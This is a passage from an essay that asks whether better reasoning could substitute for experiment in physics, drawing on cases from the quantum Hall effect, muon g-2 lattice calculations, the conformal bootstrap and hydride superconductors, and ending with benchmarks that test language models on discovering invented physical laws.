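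Einstein had added the cosmological constant to his equations in 1917, so the idea already existed. But rough estimates from quantum theory gave a value up to 10¹²⁰ times too large, and many theorists assumed that some unknown principle made the constant exactly zero.

A few cosmologists had argued for the cosmological constant before 1998 on the basis of older data. A flat universe that contains only matter has an age of two-thirds of 1/*H*, where *H* is the present rate of expansion. With a modern value of *H*, that is 9.3 billion years, but the oldest stars are at least 12 billion years old. Adding the constant raises the age to 13.5 billion years. Surveys of galaxies had also found only about a third of the matter that a flat universe would need. The main alternative was a curved universe with little matter and no constant, which would be about 11 billion years old. That age did not rule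 it out, because *H* and the ages of stars were still so uncertain in 1995. A very good reasoner might already have thought acceleration more likely than not, but would have needed the supernova measurements, or some other new data, to be sure.

### The quantum Hall effects

Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, is a harder test of whether physics needs experiments, because its fundamental equation is already known. When a current flows along a thin strip in a magnetic field *B*, the field pushes the electrons sideways and a voltage builds up across the strip. This voltage divided by the current is the Hall resistance. According to classical physics, it equals *B*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of electrons per unit area and *e* is the size of each electron's charge, so it should change smoothly as *n* changes.

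In 1980 the German physicist Klaus von Klitzing measured it in a silicon transistor, which confines electrons to a flat layer. He cooled the transistor to within two degrees of absolute zero and applied a very strong field. As he added electrons, the Hall resistance stayed level for a while, dropped, and stayed level again, at values of

*R* = *h*/*ie*² ≈ 25,813/*i* ohms

where *h* is Planck's constant and *i* is a whole number. As Schindler notes, physicists had expected steps of some kind but not their extraordinary precision. Von Klitzing's values matched the formula to within a few parts per million, although his samples contained impurities.

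Robert Laughlin explained the precision in 1981. Imagine joining the ends of the strip to make a hoop, and slowly passing a magnetic flux through the hole. Once the flux has grown by *h*/*e*, quantum mechanics requires the electrons to be back in their original state, except that a whole number *i* of them may have crossed from one edge to the other. If the voltage between the edges is *V*, this takes an energy of *ieV*. The current is the change in energy divided by the change in flux:

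*I* = *ieV*/(*h*/*e*) = *ie*²*V*/*h*

so *V*/*I* equals *h*/*ie*². The argument requires that the electrons in the middle of the strip cannot absorb small amounts of energy, but the details of the impurities don't matter. Its ingredients were about twenty years old. A better reasoner could have found it before von Klitzing's experiment.

In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard of Bell Labs reported a step in the Hall resistance where *i* is one-third. They were using a much purer material and hoping to see the electrons freeze into a crystal. A strong magnetic field gives the electrons a large number of states with the same energy, and at this step they fill a third of them. Ten electrons can occupy 30 states in about 30 million ways, and 100 electrons can occupy 300 states in more than 10⁸¹ ways. Physicists usually start with independent electrons and add the repulsion between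 them as a small correction, but that doesn't work here because only the repulsion gives one arrangement a lower energy than another.

Laughlin guessed the answer within a year. If a complex number *z* stands for each electron's position in the layer, his formula for their quantum state is

ψ = ∏(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)³ × exp(−Σ|*z*ᵢ|²/4ℓ²)

The product covers every pair of electrons, and the field determines the length ℓ. ψ falls quickly to zero as two electrons approach each other, so they keep well apart. The power has to be odd because swapping two electrons must reverse the sign of ψ. With a power of 3, the electrons fill exactly a third of the states. Laughlin's theory, which had no adjustable parameters, also implied that disturbances in the layer carry a third of an electron's charge, and experimenters detected these charges in 1997.

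Physicists had known the equation for electrons that repel each other since the 1920s, but nobody derived the fractional quantum Hall effect from it before the experiment. They probably could have found a strong hint. In 1983 theorists solved the equation by computer for up to six electrons and found that the one-third state was special. Six electrons can occupy 18 states in 18,564 ways, and symmetry reduces the work further, so a 1970s computer could have done the calculation. This counts against the later argument by Laughlin and David Pines that nobody could deduce such behaviour from the equations alone. A calculation for six electrons doesn't prove what a real sample will do, but it would have given somebody a reason to look. Before the experiment, physicists had no reason to choose that calculation over the others they might have done.

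### Topological insulators and twisted graphene

Theorists did predict topological insulators before experiments found them. These materials do not conduct electricity inside but must conduct along their edges or surfaces. In 2005 Charles Kane and Eugene Mele predicted such a state in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but the effect there was far too weak to use. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shou-Cheng Zhang calculated that a layer of mercury telluride thicker than about 6.3 nanometres would be a better candidate. Laurens Molenkamp's group in Würzburg tested this in 2007. Thin layers insulated, while thicker ones conducted along their edges with a resistance close to the predicted *h*/2*e*², or about 12,900 ohms.

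The calculation was feasible because electrons in these materials behave almost independently, so theorists could work out the possible states of a single electron and then fill those states with electrons. But they were using mathematics that others had developed to explain von Klitzing's steps. Without that unexpected result in 1980, theorists might have taken much longer to ask the right question. In 2019 researchers ran similar calculations on nearly 27,000 known crystals and classed more than a quarter of them as topological, including some that had been in laboratories for decades.

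Twisted bilayer graphene shows how far this kind of calculation goes. If one sheet of graphene lies on another at a small angle θ, the two grids of atoms form a larger pattern that repeats every *a*/(2 sin(θ/2)), where *a* is 0.246 nanometres. In 2011 Rafi Bistritzer and Allan MacDonald calculated that at about 1.05 degrees, where the pattern repeats every 13 nanometres, some of the electrons would have almost the same energy whatever their momentum. Physicists call this a flat band. Electrons in a flat band hardly move, so their repulsion matters much more. The band spans about 0.01 electron volts or less, while the repulsion between electrons one repeat apart is around 0.02 electron volts.

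Pablo Jarillo-Herrero's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built devices at this angle because of the prediction. In 2018 the group reported that the material becomes a superconductor when cooled to within about 1.7 degrees of absolute zero. Bistritzer and MacDonald's calculation showed where repulsion would take over but not what state would result. Some theorists had argued that flat bands in general might help superconductivity, but nobody had derived it for this material. It is unclear whether a better reasoner could have done so, because theorists who know the result still disagree about the mechanism. A method that derives the superconductivity from the equation without using the 2018 data, and also gives the right answer for materials that don't superconduct, could settle the question.

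### How often observation comes first

We can't judge how common surprises are from hand-picked cases. Schindler went through the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024, counting a prize for two separate achievements as two awards. Of the resulting 71 awards, 33 were for a new kind of thing or a new property of a known one. For each of these, he recorded when somebody first observed it and when somebody first had a broadly correct idea of what it was. He also coded how the Nobel Foundation's documents describe them, with a second coder as a check.

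| | Observed first | Predicted first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discoveries | 19 | 14 |
| Described as surprising | 19 | 1 |
| Median years between observation and correct idea | 1 | 38 |

The one surprising prediction is the integer quantum Hall effect.

A discovery counts as "observed first" if a theory existed but didn't guide the experimenters. In 1965, for example, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected radiation from the early universe without knowing that theorists had predicted it in the 1940s. Schindler gives the first evidence for quarks and the first planet found around another Sun-like star as similar cases. If the question is instead whether a reasoner could have had the idea beforehand, these three belong with the discoveries that theory made first, and the count becomes 16 to 17.

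The time lags favour Amodei's side of the argument. Theorists typically needed a year to explain a surprise, while experimenters needed decades to confirm a prediction, so faster thinking would save less time than faster experiments. But the Nobel committee almost always waits for an explanation before it rewards a surprise, so the figures leave out most unexplained surprises, including dark matter, which astronomers have been unable to identify since the 1930s. The figures also leave out predictions that failed.

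*Polydoxon* is a recent name for the collection of theories that physicists are considering. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) uses the concept to sort the Nobel Prizes in physics since 1901 into new theories, surprising experiments, experiments that favour some theories over others, and techniques that make later discoveries possible. The first prize recognised Wilhelm Röntgen's surprising discovery of X-rays, which prompted many new theories. Surprising experiments like this add to the list of hypotheses, unlike tests, which shorten it.

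In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) coded 761 major discoveries from all the sciences, using the publication that announced each one. They are the 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022 and another 228 from textbook lists of great scientists. The scientists used observation in 94 per cent of cases, tested a hypothesis in 81 per cent and ran an experiment in 75 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the discoveries involved neither observation nor experiment, among them Roger Penrose's mathematical work on black holes.

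These figures don't measure how often reasoning can replace data. A theorist may collect no data but still depend on other people's measurements, and an experimenter may be confirming an earlier prediction. Krauss also reports that every Nobel discovery required a sophisticated method or instrument, but his definition includes mathematical and statistical methods. Penrose's proof therefore counts, and so would a discovery that a superintelligence made by reasoning alone.

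Krauss's more useful results concern physical instruments. In *Discovery tools* (2026), he classes 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries as methods or instruments in their own right. He also examines ten tools, including the laser, the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and the particle accelerator, that each led to at least four later Nobel discoveries. Their inventors were usually trying to overcome a practical defect in an earlier tool, and most spent less than $1,000 in today's money. Ernest Lawrence's first accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), Krauss traces more than 350 fields of science to new tools, though about a quarter of these fields, such as laser physics, are the study of the tool itself.

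*Predictable serendipity* (2026) also links chance discoveries to instruments. Scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries, and these moments tended to come soon after a new tool was built. This is plausible, and fits the discovery of the fractional Hall effect, which depended on purer material. But measuring how much a new instrument raises the chance of a discovery would require a list of all new instruments, including those that led to no discovery. Krauss acknowledges that we hear only about published methods.

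### The theory inside an experiment

One objection to this count is that nobody experiments without a theory. Charles Townes, who invented the forerunner of the laser, relied on a process that Einstein had described in 1917. The supernova teams needed general relativity to infer the history of the universe's expansion from the brightness and colour of supernovae. Even the Bell Labs group had an idea about electron crystals, though that idea was wrong.

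The objection is right that designing an experiment takes theory, but that theory need not predict what the experiment will find. Tsui and his colleagues could measure a resistance correctly with no notion of a state that is one-third full. So the role of theory in designing experiments doesn't show that better theorists could have skipped them.

Better theorists would get more surprises out of the same measurements. The number of argon atoms Davis found was puzzling only because Bahcall had calculated how many there should be, and the Rome group's result mattered because theorists had worked out how fast a nucleus should absorb Yukawa's particle. Theory also affects which data physicists keep. Bunches of protons cross in the Large Hadron Collider up to 40 million times a second, and the experiments can keep full records of only a few thousand of these crossings. Physicists choose most of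 these using criteria based on the particles they know and the ones they hope to find, so they may be throwing away evidence of something nobody has proposed.

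## Where theory and calculation have been the bottleneck

In some parts of physics, experimenters have measured a quantity more accurately than theorists can predict it, or have collected decades of data on a material whose behavior nobody can explain. A better reasoner could make progress on these problems without a new instrument.

Theorists in this position may have the right equation and know which number they want from it, but lack a method or computer good enough to calculate it. Or they may have the equation but not know what kind of solution to look for, in which case a faster computer hardly helps. Many real problems involve both difficulties, but the distinction still matters for guessing what a superintelligence would add. It could supply ideas by thinking, but for heavy calculations it would also need hardware, unless it found much better methods.

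### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon behaves like a bar magnet, and a number called *g* describes the magnet's strength. Dirac's equation gives a *g* of exactly 2. The actual value is slightly larger because the muon emits and reabsorbs other particles, and physicists express the excess as *a* = (*g* − 2)/2. Every kind of particle that affects the muon contributes to *a*, including any undiscovered ones. Physicists can therefore look for new particles by measuring *a* accurately, provided that theorists can calculate what the known ones contribute.

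At Fermilab, near Chicago, physicists sent muons round a magnetic ring with a radius of 7.1 metres. In the ring's field *B*, a muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. The difference between the two rates is

*ω* = *aeB*/*m*

where *e* is the muon's charge and *m* its mass. This difference would vanish if *g* were exactly 2, so the experiment measures *a* directly. The axis gains one full turn about every 29 laps. When a muon decays, it tends to emit its most energetic positrons along this axis, so the number of such positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls at the rate *ω*. Probes containing water or petroleum jelly measure the field. The final result, from Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, has an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Including an earlier experiment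 at Brookhaven brings this down to 124.

The consensus prediction is about four times less precise, at 530 parts per billion. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, put it together from these parts:

| Contribution to *a* | Value (× 10⁻¹¹) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
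| Strong force, vacuum polarisation | 7,045 | 61 |
| Strong force, light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total prediction | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurement | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The strong force supplies only about 60 millionths of the total but nearly all the uncertainty. Theorists calculate the electromagnetic part as a series in α/π, where α is the fine-structure constant. α/π is about 0.002, so the terms shrink quickly and five are enough. At low energies, the strong force is too strong for such a series to work. Physicists have had the equations of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, since the 1970s, but could not solve them for this purpose.

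### From collision data to a grid

For decades they got round the problem by measuring. The largest strong-force contribution, vacuum polarisation, arises when a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks. The same thing happens openly when an electron and a positron annihilate into a photon that then produces particles made of quarks, called hadrons. A formula connects the two:

*a*(vacuum polarisation) = (α*m*/3π)² ∫ *K*(*s*)*R*(*s*)/*s*² d*s*

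Here *s* is the square of the collision energy, *R* measures how often collisions at that energy produce hadrons, and *K* is a known function that varies slowly. The factor of 1/*s*² gives low energies the most weight, and pairs of pions account for nearly three-quarters of the total. An article from Penn State describes this approach as reinterpreting thousands of experimental results to get a single number.

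The 2020 consensus prediction, which relied on such data, was 116,591,810 ± 43 in the units of the table. Fermilab's first result, reported in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), was 3.3 standard deviations higher. Combining it with the Brookhaven result widened the gap to 4.2 standard deviations. The gap between the 2020 prediction and the final measurement would be nearly six, above the usual threshold of five for claiming a discovery.

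Lattice QCD solves the equations numerically on a grid of points in space and time. Quantum theory gives every possible arrangement of the fields a weight, and a computer picks arrangements at random in proportion to their weights. From these samples, physicists work out *C*(*t*), which describes how strongly a disturbance in the quarks is related to another one a time *t* later. The muon's contribution is then

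*a*(vacuum polarisation) = α² ∫ *K*(*t*)*C*(*t*) d*t*

with another known function *K*. No measured collision rate appears in this formula.

*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the most precise calculation, by two collaborations called BMW and DMZ. They simulate boxes of space, most of them about 6 femtometres wide, which is several times the width of a proton. The finest grid has 128 points along each side and 192 in time, about 400 million in all. Real space presumably has no grid, so the team repeats the calculation at seven spacings and extrapolates to a spacing of zero. They kept the data multiplied by secret random numbers until the analysis was finished, so nobody could steer it towards the experimental value.

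The BMW group's first sub-percent calculation, which *Nature* published on the day of Fermilab's announcement in April 2021, closed more than half of the gap between the measurement and the prediction based on collision data. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Later calculations by BMW and other groups were even closer to the measurement. The 2025 consensus prediction therefore used an average of lattice results instead of the collision data. The measured value is now higher than the prediction by 38 ± 63 units, so the two agree within the uncertainty. The discrepancy disappeared because the prediction rose by 223 units, as the measurement has hardly changed since 2021.

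The calculation still relies on some measurements. A grid gives only ratios between quantities, so physicists have to supply at least one measured quantity to set the scale. BMW first used the mass of the omega particle and later the rate at which pions decay. They also tune the quark masses until the simulated particles have the right masses. The latest version takes the longest-range part of the integral, less than 5 per cent of the total, from collision data, because the simulations are noisy there and the collision experiments agree with each other. With these inputs, Stokes and colleagues calculate a value within half a standard deviation of the measured moment.

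Lattice QCD has replaced a huge set of measured rates with a handful of constants. It can also help physicists get more precise values for those constants from measurements. CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026) reports that a lattice calculation has reduced the uncertainty on the strength of the strong force to 0.5%.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up*, the BMW group started in 2014 with predictions ten times less precise than those based on collisions, and needed a decade of new techniques and faster computers to catch up. Stokes and colleagues list some of the techniques, including algorithms that got more statistics out of the same computing time and a way to treat the most troublesome low-energy states exactly. A superintelligence might have found these techniques sooner, but would still have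 needed supercomputers to run them.

### Who is right about the pions?

The collision data should give the same answer as the lattice calculations, but most of the older data do not. In 2023, CMD-3, a detector in Novosibirsk, recorded more pion pairs than earlier experiments had. Its results differ from those of KLOE, an Italian experiment, by more than five standard deviations. Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific reason to discard any of the data sets and concluded that they could not meaningfully combine them.

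The newest evidence comes from the BABAR detector in California, which stopped taking data in 2008. Its team published a pion measurement in 2009 that used about half the data and identified each particle as a pion or a muon. *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) uses all the data and separates pion pairs from muon pairs statistically, based on the different angles at which they fly apart. In the most important range of energies, the new rate is about 2 per cent higher than the old one. It agrees with CMD-3 and with recent lattice calculations, but it differs from KLOE by 4.2 standard deviations and from BESIII, an experiment in Beijing, by 3.0.

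This favours the lattice result, but not conclusively, because the new BABAR value is also within two standard deviations of the 2009 one, and combining them gives a value in between. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g−2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller, related contribution and found that it differs by 4.6 standard deviations from estimates that use collision data without CMD-3. The lattice results and the older pion data therefore conflict on more than one quantity.

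Part of the trouble may lie in the theory that experimenters use to interpret their collisions. Electrons, positrons and pions give off extra photons, and experimenters correct for these with simulations. CMD-3 found a lopsided pattern of pions that the usual simulation, which treats pions as points, could not reproduce. Theorists reproduced it by accounting for the pion's internal structure. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, explain that this effect cancels out of CMD-3's total rate, but that similar effects may not cancel in BABAR, KLOE and BESIII, which rely on a photon emitted before the collision. If they do not, better calculations could reconcile some of these experiments without new collisions. Physicists are also now analysing a large amount of existing KLOE data that had not been used for this purpose.

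Theorists have not yet produced a prediction as precise as Fermilab's measurement. Hertzog and Hoferichter estimate that if they did, the comparison could reveal new particles with masses of up to about 600 GeV, even if the particles had no special features that increased their effect. With the present uncertainty, the same formula gives a limit of about 340 GeV.

### Critical exponents and the Space Shuttle

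The muon calculation needs measured constants. Some other quantities in physics are pure numbers that theorists can calculate without measurements, once they know what kind of system they are studying.

Liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at about 2.17 degrees above absolute zero. Close to that temperature, fluctuations in the liquid become related over longer and longer distances. The distance grows as

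ξ ∝ |*T* − *T*c|^−ν

where *T*c is the critical temperature. The exponent ν does not depend on the details of the atoms. Certain magnets have the same ν as helium, because what matters is the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered, which for these systems is that of a circle.

Gravity interferes with measurements of ν, because the weight of the liquid makes the pressure, and so *T*c, differ slightly between the top and bottom of a sample. In 1992 physicists flew a sample on the Space Shuttle Columbia and measured its heat capacity at temperatures within a few billionths of a degree of the transition. They obtained a ν of 0.6709 ± 0.0001.

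The conformal bootstrap finds the exponent from consistency conditions, much as the scattering bootstrap looks for string amplitudes. At the critical temperature the system looks the same at every magnification. Take the correlation between fluctuations at four points. One can calculate it by pairing points 1 and 2 and points 3 and 4, or by pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and both must give the same answer. This leads to equations of the form

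Σ λ² *F*(Δ) = 0

The sum covers every kind of fluctuation the system can have. For each kind, Δ describes how quickly correlations fade with distance, *F* is a known function and λ is an unknown strength. Because λ² cannot be negative, the equation cannot hold if some way of combining its parts makes every term positive. A computer tries values of Δ and discards any for which it finds such a combination.

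After enough of this, only a small region of possible values survives. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019) applied the method to helium's class of systems. As *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) recounts, the search ran over three values of Δ and three ratios of strengths at once. The relevant Δ came out at about 1.5114, and since ν = 1/(3 − Δ), this gives

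ν = 0.671754 ± 0.000099

The calculation is about as precise as the shuttle experiment, and their results differ by more than eight times the experiment's stated error. For simpler fluids and magnets, whose exponent is near 0.63, the bootstrap is hundreds of times more precise than any experiment.

According to the 2023 review, the bootstrap "decisively rules out" the shuttle's value, though strictly it does so only for the mathematical model. Helium could in principle belong to a different class, but nobody has a good reason to think so, and computer simulations of the model agree with the bootstrap. More likely, the experiment's stated error is too small. Physicists extract ν by fitting the heat capacity to a curve with several correction terms, and the result is sensitive to how they choose those terms. Reanalyzing the existing data might show where the difference comes from, but another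 experiment in orbit would be more convincing.

The principle behind the bootstrap dates from the early 1970s. Physicists used it in two dimensions in the 1980s, but turning it into a practical numerical method for higher dimensions took until 2008, when four physicists showed how. Computers had improved enormously by then, but somebody also had to notice that physicists could make progress by proving that certain values were impossible, without solving the equations.

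### Colliding black holes

The equations of general relativity, completed in 1915, describe how two black holes orbit each other, but for most of the following century nobody could solve them for this case. There is no exact formula for the motion. Physicists began trying to solve the equations by computer in the 1960s, but decades later their programs still crashed before the black holes had completed an orbit or two.

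Speed was not the main obstacle. Six of Einstein's ten equations describe how space changes over time, and the other four restrict what it can look like at any moment. An exact solution that satisfies the four restrictions at the start satisfies them for ever. A computer makes small errors, so the restrictions fail by some amount *C*, and when physicists wrote the equations in the usual ways, *C* could grow exponentially until it swamped everything else. But *C* is zero in any true solution, so adding multiples of it to the equations does not change the physics. With suitable multiples the errors die away, roughly as

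d*C*/d*t* = −κ*C*

where κ is a positive number that the programmer chooses.

In 2005 Frans Pretorius combined this trick with a better choice of coordinates and simulated two black holes through a complete orbit, their merger, and the settling down of the merged black hole. Within months, teams in Brownsville, Texas, and at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center did the same with another method, which mostly required changing how the coordinates moved in their existing programs. Other groups soon followed, and the speed of this spread suggests that researchers had lacked an idea rather than computing power.

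The breakthrough in solving Einstein's equations for merging black holes came ten years before LIGO's first detection. LIGO searches its noisy data by comparing them with predicted waves called templates, of which it had about 250,000 in 2015. If the best template matches a real wave by only 97 per cent, the search reaches 97 per cent as far as it would with a perfect match. It then covers 0.97³, or about 91 per cent, of the volume and misses about 9 per cent of the events. A search for any sudden disturbance, made without detailed templates, was the first to pick up the signal of September 2015. But physicists needed solutions of Einstein's equations to learn that the signal came from two black holes and how heavy they were.

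Louder signals require more accurate templates. An error in a template starts to distort the results when the mismatch exceeds roughly

*n*/(2ρ²)

where *n* is the number of properties that physicists want to estimate and ρ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With eight properties, the first signal, which had a ρ of 24, allowed a mismatch of about 0.7 per cent. A signal in January 2025 had a ρ of about 80, which allows 0.06 per cent. The Einstein Telescope and Cosmic Explorer, two detectors that physicists hope to build, could record some signals with a ρ of 1,000, and the limit would be 0.0004 per cent.

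In 2020 Michael Pürrer and Carl-Johan Haster estimated that for detectors of this kind, full simulations would have to become about ten times more accurate and the faster approximate models about a thousand times. Otherwise physicists would get wrong masses from excellent data, or might mistake an error in a template for a failure of general relativity. The remaining work is mostly developing accurate methods and doing a great deal of computing, rather than finding a new idea.

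### Superconductors with and without a theory

The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury he had cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Quantum mechanics was developed about 15 years later. For the next three decades, as Anderson noted, physicists had its laws but no explanation of superconductivity. Bohr, Heisenberg and Feynman were among those who tried to find one.

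John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer succeeded in 1957. When an electron passes through a crystal, it pulls the atoms slightly towards it, and this can attract a second electron. Cooper had shown the year before that in a metal even a very weak attraction binds electrons into pairs. The full theory gives the temperature at which superconductivity sets in as

*T*c ≈ 1.13 *T*v e^(−1/λ)

where *T*v expresses the typical frequency of the atoms' vibrations as a temperature and λ is the strength of the attraction. This formula explains a good deal of the delay. The usual method of adding small corrections, here proportional to λ, λ² and so on, fails because every one of those corrections to e^(−1/λ) is exactly zero. Somebody who calculated the first million terms would find no superconductivity. To get anywhere, a theorist had to guess that the electrons form a different kind of state,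 as Laughlin later did for the fractional quantum Hall effect.

In 1950 two groups found that heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at lower temperatures, which showed that atomic vibrations play a part in superconductivity. But Herbert Fröhlich had proposed this before he knew of the results. A better reasoner could plausibly have worked out the theory by the 1930s, starting from the known equation and the fact that superconductors exist.

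In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM discovered superconductivity at around 30 degrees above absolute zero in a compound of copper and oxygen. Some other compounds in the same family, the cuprates, superconduct above 130 degrees at ordinary pressure. After forty years and tens of thousands of papers, physicists still have no agreed theory of why cuprates superconduct at such high temperatures. The standard method for calculating the properties of a solid treats its electrons as nearly independent, and it does badly with these materials. It predicts that the parent compound of Bednorz and Müller's superconductor is a metal, but the compound is an insulator.

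Many theorists study a simplified version called the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a square grid and repel each other when two share a point. Each point can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold both, so *N* points have 4ᴺ arrangements. That is about four billion for 16 points and 10⁶⁰ for 100. Lattice QCD handles similarly large numbers by random sampling, which works because the weights of the arrangements are positive. In the Hubbard model, away from special cases, some weights are negative. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the sampling noise overwhelms the result as the grid grows or the temperature falls. Lattice QCD has the same problem with the dense matter inside a neutron star. Some such problems may be hard for any reasoner. Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved in 2005 that a general cure for the negative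 weights would also solve a class of problems for which nobody has found, or expects to find, a fast method.

Physicists may not need a general cure, because they only want to solve particular models. In 2024 a team that combined two approximate methods reported that a version of the Hubbard model superconducts at roughly the electron densities where cuprates do. This numerical result for a simplified model is encouraging, but it does not yet give physicists an explanation they agree on or a way to predict which material would superconduct at higher temperatures. Explaining the cuprates may therefore require both a better calculation and a new idea, and a lack of data is not the main obstacle.

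Hydrides, which are compounds rich in hydrogen, show what happens when physicists have both. The theory of 1957 says that fast vibrations raise *T*c, and light atoms vibrate fast. In 1968 Neil Ashcroft pointed out that solid metallic hydrogen should therefore be an excellent superconductor, and in 2004 he suggested that compounds containing a lot of hydrogen might do nearly as well at lower pressures. Once computers could search for stable crystals and calculate their vibrations, theorists began to predict specific compounds, and experimenters made some of them by squeezing samples between diamonds:

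| Compound | Predicted *T*c | Measured *T*c |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur hydride (H₃S) | 191–204 K (2014) | 203 K (2015) |
| Lanthanum hydride (LaH₁₀) | 274–286 K (2017) | 250 K (2019) |
| Calcium hydride (CaH₆) | 220–235 K (2012) | 215 K (2022) |

The temperatures are in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and the pressures are more than a million times that of the atmosphere. Room temperature is about 293 K. Some measurements were made at different pressures from the predictions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the agreement is remarkable for a formula with an exponential, which can make *T*c very sensitive to λ. In the simple version above, raising λ from 0.20 to 0.22 increases *T*c by more than half. In hydrides λ is much larger, so small errors in it affect *T*c less.

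The table simplifies the discovery of sulphur hydride. Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz was testing a different prediction, that ordinary hydrogen sulphide would superconduct at about 80 K. Under pressure the compound broke down and formed H₃S, which another team had predicted. The calculations also still rely a little on experiment, because theorists usually set the number for the repulsion between electrons to a value that has worked for other metals. Theorists have predicted far more hydrides than anyone has made, so three good results are not enough to establish how often such predictions succeed.

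### What these problems have in common

In each of these cases, physicists already have governing equations they have good reason to trust. They trust QCD because it agrees with measurements of high-energy collisions, where the force is weaker and a series approximation works. They trust general relativity because it agrees with observations of the Solar System and orbiting neutron stars, and the quantum mechanics of electrons because of a century of experiments on atoms. They can then use these equations to calculate what nobody has measured, or to calculate a value where measurements disagree. The bootstrap requires somewhat less prior knowledge because it starts from symmetry and consistency, but physicists must still know which symmetry helium has.

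Quantum gravity does not meet this condition, and neither does dark matter, because nobody knows which equations they obey.

Even a trusted equation may be incomplete, and a calculation that assumes the equation cannot reveal this. Physicists measured the muon's magnetic moment so carefully at Fermilab for this reason. Lattice QCD has replaced collision data as an input to the prediction, but it could not have replaced the measurement, because the prediction includes only the particles physicists already know about.

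Better calculation could have saved a lot of effort. When the Brookhaven team reported an unexpectedly large magnetic moment for the muon in 2001, part of the discrepancy came from a sign error in the light-by-light term, which theorists corrected within a year. The rest of the discrepancy encouraged hundreds of papers about new particles and helped to justify shipping a 15-metre magnet from Long Island to Illinois. If the 2024 lattice calculation had been possible then, physicists would have had much less reason to suspect that new particles were responsible, and might have spent those two decades looking for them elsewhere.

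## Tests of AI systems in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

Researchers can use computer simulations to test whether mathematical power can substitute for data. They write a law of nature, simulate a world that obeys it, and have a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) try to discover the law. They know the right answer and control how much data the model is given. They can also repeat the test as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the search for general relativity with a better physicist and less data.

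Researchers invent the laws because language models' training data includes physics textbooks. A model that produces the inverse-square law from planetary data may have recognised the planets and recalled the law. Another solution is to use cut-off models, which are trained only on texts from before a discovery. The alien-message puzzles on LessWrong also used invented rules, but contestants had to work from a fixed file. In most of the newer tests, the model can request more data.

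### How much the names give away

In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured how far models depend on recognising a problem. They used 97 physics problems, each with an equation that relates one quantity to several others. A model could run up to 100 experiments per problem, choosing values for the inputs and receiving the output. In the easiest version, it also got a full description of the set-up. Chen and colleagues then kept the equations the same but removed first the description, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names, so that a pendulum's length might become "var_1".

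| Model | Full information | No description | No meanings either | No names either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

A model with full information can in principle derive the equation without doing any experiments, but otherwise it has to find a formula from numbers. For example, if doubling var_1 multiplies the output by 1.41, the formula probably contains the square root of var_1. When o4-mini succeeded without names, it used about 20 experiments on average, compared with 7 with full information. Data could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge, but only on simpler problems. With ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only when they had the full description.

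These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher in every column. The size of the drop is more informative than the scores. It suggests that much of what looks like discovery in a test with familiar names is recall of textbook knowledge.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can discover altered laws of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance. The benchmark has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. In the easier tasks, the model experiments on the altered law directly, while in the harder ones the law is part of a system with other equations. The best models could find altered laws, but their success fell steeply as the systems became more complex. Adding a little noise to the measurements also lowered scores sharply. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code could make them perform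 worse, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that models tested on NewtonBench are given the relevant variables from the start. This removes a large part of the difficulty, since somebody studying falling bodies for the first time has to find out that height matters and colour doesn't. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) runs newer models on NewtonBench without noise, so it cannot show whether they handle noise any better than older models.

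### Worlds with hidden parts

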